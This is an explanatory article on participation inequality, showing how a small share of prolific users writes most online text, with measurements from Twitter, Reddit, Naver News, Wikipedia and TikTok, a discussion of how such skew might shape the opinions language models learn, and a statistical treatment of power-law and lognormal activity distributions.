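# How a few prolific posters write most online text, and what that means for the values language models learn

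## Posters, readers and the text that language models learn from

Participation inequality is the uneven distribution of posting among a website's users. On forums and social networks, a small share of users typically writes most of the posts and comments, while most people write little or only read. This matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them on huge amounts of text, some of it from such sites, and people who post more contribute more of that text. If the heaviest posters also hold unusual views, a model could end up closer to their views than to those of the general public.

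### A forum of 100 people

Imagine a town forum with 100 members. In one month, 55 of them write nothing, 40 write five comments each, and five write 160 each. Those five people write 800 of the month's 1,000 comments, which are all roughly the same length.

The 55 silent members are lurkers, users who read but rarely or never post. The five are prolific posters, users who rank near the top of a site by number of posts. Researchers choose the cut-off for each study, so they always need to state it. The top share is the fraction of all posts that the most active users write. On this forum, the top 5% of members have a top share of 80%.

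Now suppose the members disagree about closing the high street to cars.

| Group | People | Comments | People against the closure | Comments by people against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific posters | 5 | 800 | 4 | 640 |
| Occasional writers | 40 | 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Lurkers | 55 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Whole forum | 100 | 1,000 | 25 | 690 |

A person-weighted average counts each writer once. Of the 45 people who wrote anything, 14 (31%) oppose the closure. A text-weighted average counts each writer in proportion to how much they wrote, which puts opposition at 69%. A visitor who read all 1,000 comments would conclude that most of the town opposes the plan, even though a poll of the members would show three to one in favour.

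Leaving out the lurkers raises measured opposition from 25% to 31%, and counting comments instead of writers raises it from 31% to 69%. The second step adds more error only because of the numbers invented for this example. On a real forum, the lurkers might be the ones who differ most.

A few people can write most of the comments without skewing the overall balance of opinion. If only one of the five prolific posters opposed the closure, 21% of the comments would come from opponents, compared with 22% of the members, and the visitor's impression of the town would be roughly right. But it would rest on little evidence, because each prolific poster writes 16% of the comments. If one of them changed sides, the share of comments from opponents would shift by 16 points.

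Real forums can be this lopsided or worse. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* reports that the most active 1% of users wrote an average of 73.6% of the posts on the health sites it covers. *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination* describes a patient group in which ten of the 774 members wrote 35% of the comments.

Lurkers on real forums leave nothing to study, so Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) built their own forums for *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*. They recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits, and randomly assigned them to six private subreddits of about 87 people each. For four weeks in the summer of 2024, participants could discuss 20 political issues, and the researchers surveyed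 them weekly whether or not they posted. In total, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, about 18 each, and 189 wrote none. Some of the 189 had also ignored the weekly surveys. The researchers classed them as having merely joined, and used "lurker" only for those who took part but never commented.

In the surveys, people who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were more likely to write nothing. But among those who did write, people who found the discussions toxic tended to write more, as did those who felt their opinions were far from the group's. This is some reason to expect heavy writers to be unusual, but it is not yet evidence that their opinions lean in a particular direction. Most participants were liberals who largely agreed with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how the comments would have leaned on a divided forum.

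### The production-consumption gap

In *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a 2025 preprint, since revised, Lisa Oswald, William Small Schulz, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues call the general pattern the production-consumption gap. A small minority of very active users produces most of the political content online, while the majority consumes it and stays largely silent. They consider this pattern consistent across periods, platforms and cultures. In the title's metaphor, visible content is the tip of the iceberg and public opinion is the mass under the water.

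They also argue, as Iyer (2025) explains in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, that citizens who read political posts and researchers who analyse them form a distorted picture of what other people think. Journalists and others then pass on the researchers' findings, which can mislead people who never use social media, including legislators. People can misjudge which side has the majority. They can also misjudge the spread of opinion, mistaking a public clustered around the middle for two hostile camps. The error may reinforce itself, because a person who keeps seeing a stance that seems widely accepted may adopt it.

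Counting posts can show that a few people write most of the content, but the claim that readers draw the wrong conclusion from it is psychological and needs its own evidence. Hedrih (2026), in *Americans systematically overestimate how many social media users contribute to harmful online behavior*, reports some from three American studies. Participants guessed that 43% of Reddit users post severely toxic comments and that 47% of Facebook users share false news, while the actual shares were between 3% and 8.5%. These guesses show readers mistaking a large share of the comments for a large share of the people. Because they concern conduct rather than opinion, they do not show that readers misjudge how many people hold a given view.

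Oswald and her co-authors acknowledge that loud minorities existed before the internet, but they think the internet added a larger audience and ranking algorithms that push toxic content up the page. One remedy they suggest is to show users how many people viewed a post next to how many shared it, so that silent readers are counted too. Language models are trained on the comments, which contain no record of the people who read them and wrote nothing.

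### From web text to a chatbot

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. During training, a program takes a passage that somebody wrote, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this for each token in the whole collection of text.

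That collection is the pretraining corpus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble it from across the internet, then clean it, filter out some harmful material and remove duplicates. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is the first half of an angry forum thread, the model will tend to produce more of the same. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers and reward answers that human raters prefer and, for mathematics and code, answers that pass an automatic check.

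The proportions of training data are easiest to see in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the data for every stage along with the model. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and the one after that used 50 or 100 billion tokens from a mix meant to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), or about one for every 130 in pretraining. Post-training can have more influence than this ratio suggests, because it comes last and works directly on how the model answers people, which most of the web text does not. The base model is also not purely a product of the web, because Ettinger and her colleagues deliberately put instructions and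 worked reasoning into the selected material before post-training began.

### What "a model's values" can mean

A language model's values are a slippery subject, and for present purposes the phrase has to mean something one can measure.

The most common measure is a model's default opinion, which is the answer it gives to a question of value when nobody has told it whose view to take. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced a way to measure this with public opinion surveys. Pollsters have already picked topics on which opinion matters, written multiple-choice questions about them, and put those questions to large numbers of people, whose answers can be compared with the model's. In the town-forum case, one would ask the model whether the high street should close, offer "A: yes" and "B: no", and record the probability that the model gives to each letter.

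Tone can also be measured, using automatic classifiers that rate how hostile a text is, whether a person or a model wrote it. In the Reddit experiment, Oswald and colleagues used one that scores toxicity from 0 to 1, and the comments averaged a mild 0.11. Tone depends heavily on the topic. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*, the Israel–Gaza conflict drew the most toxic comments, while the economy and the climate drew calmer ones. Tone is also separate from opinion. People can express a fringe position politely or a common one with hostility, so a model could learn a group's tone without learning its political opinions.

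A model also makes choices when a task leaves it some room. A neutral summary of the high-street dispute, for example, requires it to choose which side's argument to put first and which objections to leave out. These choices probably matter more to users than survey answers do, and they are harder to score because no pollster has collected human answers to compare them with.

All of these concern what a model favours, which is different from what it knows about people's values. If someone asks a model what share of the forum's members oppose the closure, the answer is right or wrong, but if they ask whether the street *should* close, the answer shows a leaning. Bengio and colleagues distinguish more generally between a system's capabilities, which are the tasks it can perform, and its alignment, which is its propensity to use them in line with human intentions, values or norms. Being able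 to write a convincing letter from an opponent of the closure is a capability, while slipping the opponent's case into every supposedly neutral summary is a propensity.

Prolific posters could distort a model's estimate of public opinion or the position it argues for. A model might report that 69% of the town opposes the closure, the mistake that *The Tip of the Iceberg* attributes to citizens. Or it might correctly report 25% and still argue against the closure whenever the subject comes up. A test that detects one of these faults can miss the other.

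Experiments suggest that a model's estimate of a group's opinions can differ from the answers it picks. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested three openly available models on questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. In one test, the model wrote out the percentage of a group that would choose each option. In another, it picked an option, and the researchers recorded the probabilities behind the pick. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of the questions. Across six models and three sets of survey questions, it differed on about 28%. The written percentages were also closer to the real spread of human opinion, while the probabilities behind the picks were concentrated on one or two options.

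*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", in which models described a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduced them when answering as its members. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options matched human opinion less closely than equal probabilities would have.

Neither result quite measures whether a model favours a group, because in the main tests the prompt told the model to answer as a member of one, and a model can imitate a Republican without sharing Republican views. However, when Liu and colleagues dropped that instruction, the top answers still disagreed on 32% to 44% of the questions, depending on the model. A high score may not indicate shared values either. Liu and colleagues found that one model, Olmo 3.1, had seen almost no Mongolian text, yet its written percentages matched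 Mongolia's more closely than those of every other country but one. This is probably because the Mongolian answers and the model's were both spread almost evenly over the options.

### The chain from posters to models

The worry that a few prolific posters shape the values of language models depends on five links, all of which must hold. Researchers can check the first two on the platforms and the third in the training data. The fourth is mostly arithmetic, and only tests on models can settle the fifth.

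1. A few users write most of the text.
2. Those users differ from everybody else, in their opinions or in their tone. Without this, the high-street comments would have come out about right.
3. Developers collect their text. A prolific poster in a private group that no crawler can reach has no effect on the corpus.
4. Training counts text by volume, so that a member of the town forum with 160 comments pulls as hard as 32 members with five.
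5. The finished model keeps the tilt. It has to survive post-training, and it has to survive as something the model favours, not only as something it knows about the people who post.

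## How much of online writing comes from the most active users

The best-known claim about who writes online is the 90-9-1 rule. In *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality*, web usability consultant Nielsen (2006) divided the users of a typical site into 90% who read and never contribute, 9% who contribute occasionally, and 1% who account for most contributions. He offered this as a rule of thumb that participation "often more or less" follows. In his own summary of the article, reproduced in *Participation Inequality* (2006), he made the stronger claim that the 1% account for "almost all the action".

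The rule makes one claim about how many people never post and another about how unequally the rest write. Many studies have no record of the people who never post, so they can check only the second claim. This missing data causes much of the confusion in the published numbers, because the top 1% of a site's visitors is a very different group from the top 1% of its writers.

### American adults on Twitter

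The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has studied Twitter (now X) several times. It finds users through surveys instead of collecting accounts from the site, so its samples include people who never tweet. For *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, Wojcik and Hughes (2019) asked members of a representative survey panel whether they used Twitter and, if so, for their usernames. They excluded accounts that did not exist or that belonged to institutions, products or international entities, and weighted the remaining sample of 2,791 adults to match American Twitter users in general. The most active 10% wrote 80% of the tweets. The median member of that group posted 138 times a month, compared with twice for the median member of the other 90%.

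A later study by Pew Research Center (2020) found a higher share, with 10% of users writing 92% of American adults' tweets since November 2019. It covered 3,518 accounts, according to VentureBeat's *Pew finds 69% of Twitter's most prolific users are Democrats* (2020). Twitter may have become more lopsided between the two studies, but their samples and periods differ. A tenth of the earlier study's 2,791 people is also only about 280, so a few very busy accounts could shift the result. Pew Research Center's *Contending with the 80/20 rule when studying online behavior* gives an example of how small these samples can get. An estimated 3% of American adults on Twitter used the hashtag #BlackLivesMatter between November 2019 and September 2020. That estimate came from 148 respondents, an effective sample size of only 77 after adjusting for the survey's design.

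Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* reports that, among 917 public accounts, the most active 25% posted 97% of all tweets between 12 June and 12 September 2021, counting replies and retweets (reposts of somebody else's tweet). These accounts posted a median of 65 times a month, and the median for the rest was zero. The 97% is not evidence of a rise from the earlier 92%, because the 92% covered only the top 10%.

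### Two figures for political tweets

In a Pew study, 10% of Twitter users wrote 97% of the political tweets, and 6% of users wrote 73% of them. Both figures are correct, though people writing about political Twitter often cite the first and others cite the second.

Pew Research Center's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) found that the most active 10% of users wrote 97% of political tweets. It covered more than 1.1 million tweets, written from June 2018 to June 2019 by the 2,427 people in the 2018 survey who had public accounts. Political tweets made up 13% of the total. Pew used a text classifier to find tweets about national politicians, parties, institutions or acts such as voting, and added every tweet that mentioned the username of a member of Congress or another notable politician, even if it only wished them a happy birthday.

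Hughes (2019), in *A small group of prolific users*, defines the 6% differently, counting someone as a prolific political tweeter if they tweeted at least ten times in the year and mentioned national politics in at least a quarter of those tweets. This excludes someone with 2,000 political tweets out of 10,000, even though it includes someone with three out of ten. This group wrote 73% of the political tweets. Since the most active 10% wrote 97%, at least 24% must have come from people in the top tenth but outside the 6%, presumably heavy tweeters who mostly wrote about other things.

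Pew Research Center also reports that people who strongly approved or strongly disapproved of Donald Trump wrote 97% of the political tweets. This third 97% figure is easy to confuse with the other two, but it doesn't measure the share written by the most active users, because this group made up 70% of all users.

Political writing seems more concentrated than tweeting in general. The top tenth of users wrote 80% of all tweets in the 2018 sample and 97% of the political ones in the public part of the same sample. Hughes adds that the median user never tweeted about national politics that year. The gap is wide, though the comparison is a little loose because the political study left out private accounts and covered a fixed year.

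### Whole sites: Reddit and Naver News

Pew's samples include few of the most active users, who write most of the text. Researchers who collect every comment on a site avoid that problem, but they know almost nothing about who the commenters are.

Vuorio and Horne (2023), in *A lurking bias*, analysed an archive of Reddit comments from January 2015. They removed the most clearly labelled bots (accounts run by software) and comments with no author or text, which left 49.2 million comments from 2.5 million accounts. The most active 1% of accounts wrote 25% of the comments, and the most active 10% wrote 68%. Of all the accounts, 27% commented only once that month. The shares for the top 1% and top 10% were the same in October 2014.

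Vuorio and Horne conclude that their findings support the 1% rule, but a quarter of the comments is well short of "most contributions". They also label the least active 90% of commenters "lurkers", though everyone in that group had written at least one comment. The group wrote 32% of all comments, and some of its members wrote as many as 42 in the month. Vuorio and Horne concede that the rule is "not a precise fit" and treat activity as a continuum in the rest of the paper.

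The largest of these datasets comes from Naver News, South Korea's biggest news aggregator. For *Disproportionate Voices*, Kim and Noh (2025) collected the comments on the 30 articles that Naver listed each day as the most read in each of six sections. The dataset covers January 2008 to September 2020 and has 260 million comments from 6.2 million users. On average, the top 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments, while the less active half wrote 15%.

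They measured inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 when all users post equally to 1 when one user posts everything. Different distributions can have the same Gini index, so they also used the Palma index, which is the share of comments from the most active 10% of users divided by the share from the least active 40%. By both measures, inequality was highest in the politics section, also high in society and the economy, and lower in technology and in life and culture. Inequality was also greater under the most popular articles than under less popular ones.

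Inequality also rose in the weeks before the 2012 presidential election and the impeachment of President Park Geun-hye. The Gini index did not rise further before the 2017 election, which Kim and Noh attribute to inequality having stayed high after the impeachment. Three events are a small sample, but together with Pew's political figures they suggest that the most active users write a larger share of the text when the subject is politics.

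Kim and Noh also report how far the top 1% exceeded the average commenter. They subtract the average number of comments per user from a user's own count, then divide by the average. For the top 1%, the result was between 23 and 30, depending on the section. These users therefore wrote 24 to 31 times as many comments as the average commenter, or roughly 24% to 31% of the comments. The share on Reddit was similar, at 25%, although the two sites differ in language, design and subject.

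### Wikipedia, video and newer platforms

In *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015) measured how few users it takes to produce half of the content. They had almost every tweet from the spring of 2009, and 2.4% of the accounts that tweeted wrote half of them. Among Facebook users in New Orleans, about 7% of those who posted produced half of the posts over three years. On Amazon, 4% of film reviewers wrote half of the film reviews. After excluding reviews that no reader had marked as helpful, 2.5% of reviewers wrote half of the rest.

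Their Wikipedia figures look far more extreme. The top 10,000 editors, about 0.05% of the 20.8 million registered editors, made 33% of all edits. In the English edition, 2,005 people had started half of the nearly 4.5 million articles.

Pew Research Center studied TikTok, the short-video app, the same way it studied Twitter. In *How U.S. Adults Use TikTok*, Bestvater (2024) matched 869 survey respondents to their accounts and counted every public video they had posted up to November 2023. The most active 25% had made 98% of the videos. Pew also found that among YouTube's most popular channels, a tenth made 70% of the videos, but this figure covers only channels with large audiences, not ordinary users.

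For more recent years, there is better information about how many people take part than about what share of the writing comes from the most active users. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) examines the scheme in which volunteers add context to misleading posts on X. By the second half of 2024, about 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note. Including people who only rated others' notes, there were 605,000 active users, so about 7% of participants wrote any notes. A minority of these writers produced most of the notes that raters judged helpful.

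Bluesky, a rival to X, averaged 2.42 million daily active users in December 2024, about 10% of its registered users, according to *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025). By the end of that year, its users had written 810 million posts and given 3.87 billion likes, so even many active users probably read and clicked more than they wrote.

### The measurements side by side

| What people wrote | Source | Period | Who is in the denominator | Top share |
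|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, almost all accounts | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper | March–May 2009 | 12.2 million accounts that tweeted | 2.4% wrote 50% |
| Facebook posts, New Orleans | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper | 2006–2008 | 38,144 users who posted | 6.8% wrote 50% |
| Amazon film reviews | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper | 1997–2012 | 889,176 reviewers | 4% wrote 50% |
| Wikipedia edits | Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper | All edits to about 2014 | 20.8 million registered editors | 0.05% made 33% |
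| Tweets with two hashtags about a video-game controversy | Vuorio and Horne | 21–23 October 2014 | Accounts that used the hashtags | 1% wrote 37%, 10% wrote 79% |
| Reddit comments | Vuorio and Horne | January 2015 | 2.5 million accounts that commented | 1% wrote 25%, 10% wrote 68% |
| Naver News comments | Kim and Noh | 2008–2020, averaged | Users who commented on the most-read articles | 10% wrote 50% |
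| Tweets, US adults | Wojcik and Hughes | Survey of late 2018 | 2,791 users, silent ones included | 10% wrote 80% |
| Tweets on national politics, US adults | Pew Research Center | June 2018–June 2019 | 2,427 public accounts, silent ones included | 10% wrote 97% |
| The same, by frequent political tweeters | Hughes | June 2018–June 2019 | The same 2,427 accounts | 6% wrote 73% |
| Tweets, US adults | Pew Research Center | From November 2019 | 3,518 accounts, silent ones included | 10% wrote 92% |
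| Tweets, US adults | Pew Research Center | June–September 2021 | 917 public accounts, silent ones included | 25% wrote 97% |
| TikTok videos, US adults | Bestvater | All public videos to November 2023 | 869 users, silent ones included | 25% made 98% |

In every row, a minority wrote far more than its share, so the first step in the argument that prolific posters influence models seems well supported. The size of the imbalance is less certain. Much of the variation in the last column comes from how the researchers counted, so the column isn't a sound basis for ranking the platforms.

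### Lurkers in and lurkers out

How concentrated writing on Reddit appears depends on whether users who don't comment are counted. Vuorio and Horne note that the site had an estimated 120 million monthly users in 2015, while 2.5 million accounts commented in January. If the estimate is right, about 98% of users wrote no comments that month. The top 10% of commenters, about 250,000 accounts, wrote 68% of the comments but would be only 0.2% of all users. The top 1% of all users therefore wrote at least 68% of the comments, and Nielsen's rule, if anything, understates the concentration. If only commenters are counted, the rule greatly overstates it, since the top 1% wrote 25%.

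The TikTok figure also mostly reflects how many people never post. Only 40% of the users in Bestvater's study had any public videos, so the top 25% of users were about five-eighths of those who had posted publicly. It is not surprising that this large a share of posters made 98% of the videos.

Wikipedia's tiny percentages depend on counting everyone who ever registered, including people who may never have come back. Vuorio and Horne give 130,218 active contributors for January 2023. The same 10,000 top editors would be nearly 8% of that number, not 0.05%. The 8% is only an illustration, because the dates do not match and the top editors reached that rank over many years.

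The right denominator depends on the comparison. Comparing a site's text with the opinions of its whole public requires counting the people who never post, as in the town forum. Those people don't affect how far one writer outweighs another within a body of text, so the lower figures from Reddit and Naver are the right ones for that purpose.

### A week or three months

Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper have the clearest evidence on how the length of the period studied affects the result, because they measured Twitter over several periods. In one week of May 2009, 5.8% of the accounts that tweeted wrote half of the tweets. The share fell to 4.7% over two weeks, 3.7% over a month, and 2.4% over three months.

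The group of accounts that wrote half of the tweets was slightly larger over the three months (294,230) than over the week (231,620). Its share of active accounts fell because the number of accounts that tweeted at all tripled, from 4.0 million to 12.2 million, as the longer period included more people who tweet only occasionally. As a share of all 39 to 42 million Twitter accounts, including those that didn't tweet, the group was about 0.6% in the week and 0.7% in the three months.

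The same accounts mostly remain the most active over time, so measuring over a longer period would not spread the writing much more evenly across users. Of the accounts that wrote half of the tweets in the first week, 83% were still in the top group after three weeks. On Facebook, 72% of the first year's top group were still in it after three years.

Kim and Noh report that the most active tenth of Naver commenters wrote 50% of the comments and the less active half wrote 15%. Their data cover nearly 13 years and average about 42 comments per user, yet their histogram shows that most users posted only one or two. If so, the less active half cannot have written more than about 2% or 3% of all the comments, and the 15% must be an average over much shorter periods. The 50% is presumably the same kind of average, so the top tenth's share over the whole 13 years would be higher, perhaps much higher.

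Reddit's 68% covers a single month, and a year of comments would probably be more concentrated too. If the heavy writers keep writing, a collection of text that spans many years should therefore be more concentrated than the most active users' share in any one month suggests.

### Posts, words and reposts

All the figures in the table count posts, comments, edits, reviews or videos, but a person's share of a language model's training data depends on how many words they wrote. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper argue that length hardly matters on Twitter, because tweets were then limited to 140 characters. This doesn't apply to Reddit, where a comment can be one word or an essay. If the top 1% there wrote comments half as long as everybody else's, their 25% of the comments would contain 14% of the words. If their comments were twice as long, they would contain 40%. The problem is greater on Wikipedia,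 where one edit may move a comma and another may add a whole article.

Some of what active users post is reposts, which they did not write. Pew found that among the most active quarter of tweeters in 2021, retweets made up 49% of posts, replies 33% and original tweets 14%. These users wrote their replies as well as their original tweets, so about half of their posts contained something they had written.

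Removing reposts roughly halves the amount of text but does not make its authorship much more equal. The most active 25% of users posted 97% of all tweets, and 14% of those were original, which is about 13.6% of all tweets. The other 75% of users posted the remaining 3%. Even if all of their tweets were original, the top quarter would still have written 82% of the original tweets. With replies added, its share would be at least 94%. The true shares are higher, because most posts by less active users were also replies and retweets.

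*Who Contributes to the Knowledge Sharing Economy?* (2015) examined which Twitter users were the first in their part of the network to post a given link. It found that links from less active users were more likely to be new to that part of the network. Ninety accounts that posted more than 400 links a month were an exception. They belonged mainly to institutions and professional journalists, and their links were almost always new.

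Posting habits also vary by site. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that original posts were the most common activity on Bluesky, ahead of replies and reposts, around the time the site opened to the public in February 2024. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) later counted more than 1 billion new posts and nearly as many reposts. Neither result is directly comparable with Pew's 14%, which covers only the most active quarter of American Twitter users.

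### Bots and organisations

A few bots can greatly increase the share of text that comes from the most active accounts, because they can post without breaks. Vuorio and Horne removed only the most clearly labeled Reddit bots, and the busiest account left in their data wrote 13,830 comments in January 2015, or about one every three minutes around the clock. That account seems more likely to have been a bot than a person with a lot of help. It is unknown how many other accounts in the top 1% were bots.

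Kim and Noh looked for bots on Naver by checking how often the most active 1% of users posted identical or nearly identical comments. They found a small group who posted almost the same comment repeatedly, and judged the group too small to distort their results. The check would miss bots that vary their wording, although such bots were less capable in 2020 than they are now.

Pew studied the Twitter accounts of American adults who answered a questionnaire, so its sample excludes newspapers, companies, campaign groups, everyone outside the United States and most bots. Even so, 25% of the most active tenth in Wojcik and Hughes's sample said they had let automated tools post for them, compared with 15% of the rest. Because of these exclusions, Pew's figures don't describe the text that a visitor, or a program collecting tweets, would find on Twitter.

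Bots also have their own social network, Moltbook, which launched in early 2026 for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act on their own). *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that 46.3% of 15,082 accounts there posted or commented exactly once, while 6.7% did so more than 20 times. The busiest comment-only account left 2,480 comments. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) found that a very active minority dominated posting on Moltbook and, even more, commenting, much as on human platforms. A researcher who saw only the number of posts per account could not tell from this pattern whether people or programs wrote them.

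## The shape of the distribution and why it arises

In one month, 10% of Reddit's commenters wrote 68% of its comments. That figure doesn't determine the share written by the top 1% or 0.1%, which depends on the shape of the whole distribution. Researchers mostly describe this shape with either a power law or a lognormal curve. The two curves look alike over much of their range but differ sharply for the busiest few accounts.

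### The power law

In a power law, the number of users with x posts falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed negative exponent:

$$\text{number of users with } x \text{ posts} \;\propto\; x^{-a}$$

If a is 2, users with 100 posts are a hundredth as common as users with 10. When a is smaller, the frequency falls more slowly, so a larger share of users are very active. The formula goes to infinity as x approaches zero, so it can only hold above some minimum count, m. Some papers report a, the density exponent, and others report a − 1, the exponent for the number of users with at least x posts. All the exponents below are values of a, converted where necessary.

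*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the top share, with wealth as its example. The fraction of users with more than x posts is p = (x/m)^(−(a−1)). The fraction of all posts that those users wrote is (x/m)^(−(a−2)). Eliminating x/m gives

$$\text{share of the top fraction } p \;=\; p^{(a-2)/(a-1)} \qquad \text{for } a > 2$$

When a is 2.1, the top 20% hold 86% of the total. The formula also implies that the same inequality repeats at every level. If the top tenth of users write 68% of the posts, then the top tenth of that group write 68% of those posts, or 46% of all posts.

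### Exponents below two

Some online activity does not meet the condition that a is above 2. Muchnik, Pei and colleagues (2013), in *Origins of power-law degree distribution in the heterogeneity of human activity*, fitted power laws to the number of edits per user in four language editions of Wikipedia. The exponent was 1.75 for Spanish, 1.62 for Italian and Russian, and 1.57 for Hebrew. On news2.ru, a Russian site where users submit and discuss news, it was 1.98 for submissions and 1.88 for comments.

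When the exponent is 2 or less, the theoretical average is infinite and the share formula no longer applies. Any real group of editors has a finite average, but it depends mostly on the few largest counts, so the top share depends on how large those counts can get. Suppose the exponent is 1.75 and the smallest count is one edit. If nobody can make more than 10,000 edits, the top 1% of users make about 61% of them. If the limit is 100,000, they make 78%, and if it is a million, 88%. So an exponent of 1.75 alone doesn't determine how concentrated Spanish Wikipedia is.

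The number of users matters for the same reason. The largest count in a sample of n users typically grows in proportion to n^(1/(a−1)), so with an exponent of 1.75, ten times as many users makes the largest count about 22 times as high. A bigger Wikipedia would therefore look more concentrated than a smaller one even if its editors behaved the same way. With infinitely many users and no cut-off, the top 1% would make essentially all the edits.

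A milder version of this problem remains when the exponent is above 2. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated a power law with an exponent of 2.1, for which the true share of the top 1% is 66%. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000, 58% in samples of a million, and 61% in samples of 100 million. The bias shrinks as the exponent rises, and it is weaker for broader groups such as the top 10%. It is a good reason not to read much into the top 1%'s share in a survey of a few thousand people.

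Taleb and Douady also show that when groups with no members in common are pooled, the top 1% of all members account for at least as large a share of the total as the weighted average of the groups' separate top-1% shares. Text collected from many forums should therefore be at least as concentrated among a few writers as the text of the individual forums is on average.

### The lognormal and the Gini index

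In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of each user's activity follows the familiar bell curve. Its tail is long, but thinner than a power law's. One number, s, the standard deviation of log activity, determines all the top shares:

$$\text{share of the top fraction } p \;=\; \Phi(s - z)$$

Here Φ(y) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below y, and z is the point with a fraction p of the curve above it. For the top 10%, z is 1.28, and for the top 1% it is 2.33.

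The formula comes from comparing the author of a random comment with a random user. Prolific users write more of the comments, so the author of a random comment tends to be more active. If activity is lognormal, the log activity of authors chosen this way follows a bell curve with the same width as the one for users, but centred s standard deviations higher. The threshold for the top group is z standard deviations above the users' centre, so it is z − s above the new centre, and the top group's share of comments is Φ(s − z).

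The Gini index needs no assumption about the curve. It is the average difference between two users' activity, taken over all pairs, divided by twice the mean:

$$G \;=\; \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{n^2 \mu}$$

where n is the number of users, μ is the mean number of posts, x is each user's count and the sum takes each pair of users once. On the town forum of 100 people, G is 0.86. Leaving out the lurkers lowers it to 0.69, although nobody's comments have changed. A Gini index is thus as sensitive to the choice of denominator as a top share is.

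### Fitting both curves to Reddit

Vuorio and Horne's count of Reddit comments in January 2015 shows how much the choice of curve matters. If the top 10% of accounts wrote 68% of the comments, the power law must have an exponent of about 2.20 and the lognormal an s of about 1.75. The average of 19.7 comments per account fixes the scale of each curve. The other figures in the table below are predictions from these two curves.

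| Reddit comments, January 2015 | Power law | Lognormal | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 10% (used for the fit) | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Share of the top 1% | 46% | 28% | 25% |
| Comments needed to enter the top 10% | 22 | 40 | About 43 |
| Comments by the busiest account | About 700,000 | About 24,000 | 13,830 |

An account with 700,000 comments in a month would have to post one about every four seconds without a break. The lognormal does much better. Its prediction for the busiest account is also too high, but Vuorio and Horne had removed the most obvious bots, which presumably took out some of the largest counts.

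This is an illustration rather than a proper test, because both curves treat activity as continuous, while comment counts are whole numbers starting at one. The fitted power law starts at 3.3 comments, so it excludes the 27% of accounts that commented once, and the lognormal places about a tenth of accounts below half a comment. A whole-number power law starting at one also fits poorly. To reach an average of 19.7 comments, it needs an exponent of about 2.03, which would mean that 62% of accounts commented exactly once, rather than 27%. A power law might still fit the busier accounts alone. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) warns more generally that quantities calculated from an assumed law can match the data much less well than a direct check of the law would suggest.

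The gap between the two curves widens among the most active accounts. The busiest 0.1% of accounts write 31% of the comments under the power law and 9% under the lognormal. Those accounts have a large effect on the effective number of writers, which is the number of equally active writers whose average would be as noisy as the average over the actual comments.

The Gini index is 0.71 for the fitted power law and 0.78 for the lognormal, even though the top 1% of accounts write a far larger share of the text under the power law. The index is higher for the lognormal because it also reflects inequality at the bottom, and the lognormal has more accounts that write almost nothing.

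### Testing for a power law

Researchers have often identified power laws by eye. On logarithmic axes, a power law gives a straight line when the number of users is plotted against the number of posts, or when each user's activity is plotted against their rank. But other distributions can also look roughly straight. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, which has a much thinner tail. All three samples looked approximately straight on logarithmic axes.

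*Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also shows that reading the exponent off such a line can give a badly wrong value. When Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a true exponent of 2.5, a straight line through the histogram gave between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the binning and the type of data. These estimates are well below the critical value of 2, although the true exponent is above it. Lines fitted to the rank plot came much closer, at 2.49 to 2.57, but a good estimate of the exponent doesn't show that the data follow a power law.

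Their stricter procedure has three steps:

1. Find the count above which a power law fits best, and estimate the exponent from the values above it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the exponent that makes the observed data most probable.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and measure how far each strays from its own best fit. If no more than 10% of them stray further than the real data do, reject the power law.
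3. Compare the power law with rival curves, including the lognormal, by asking which makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be chance.

Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 datasets thought to follow power laws. Seventeen passed the second step. In the third, they could rule out the exponential for 21 of the 24 but the lognormal for only one, which had already failed the second step. Only the frequency of words in English text was a truly convincing power law.

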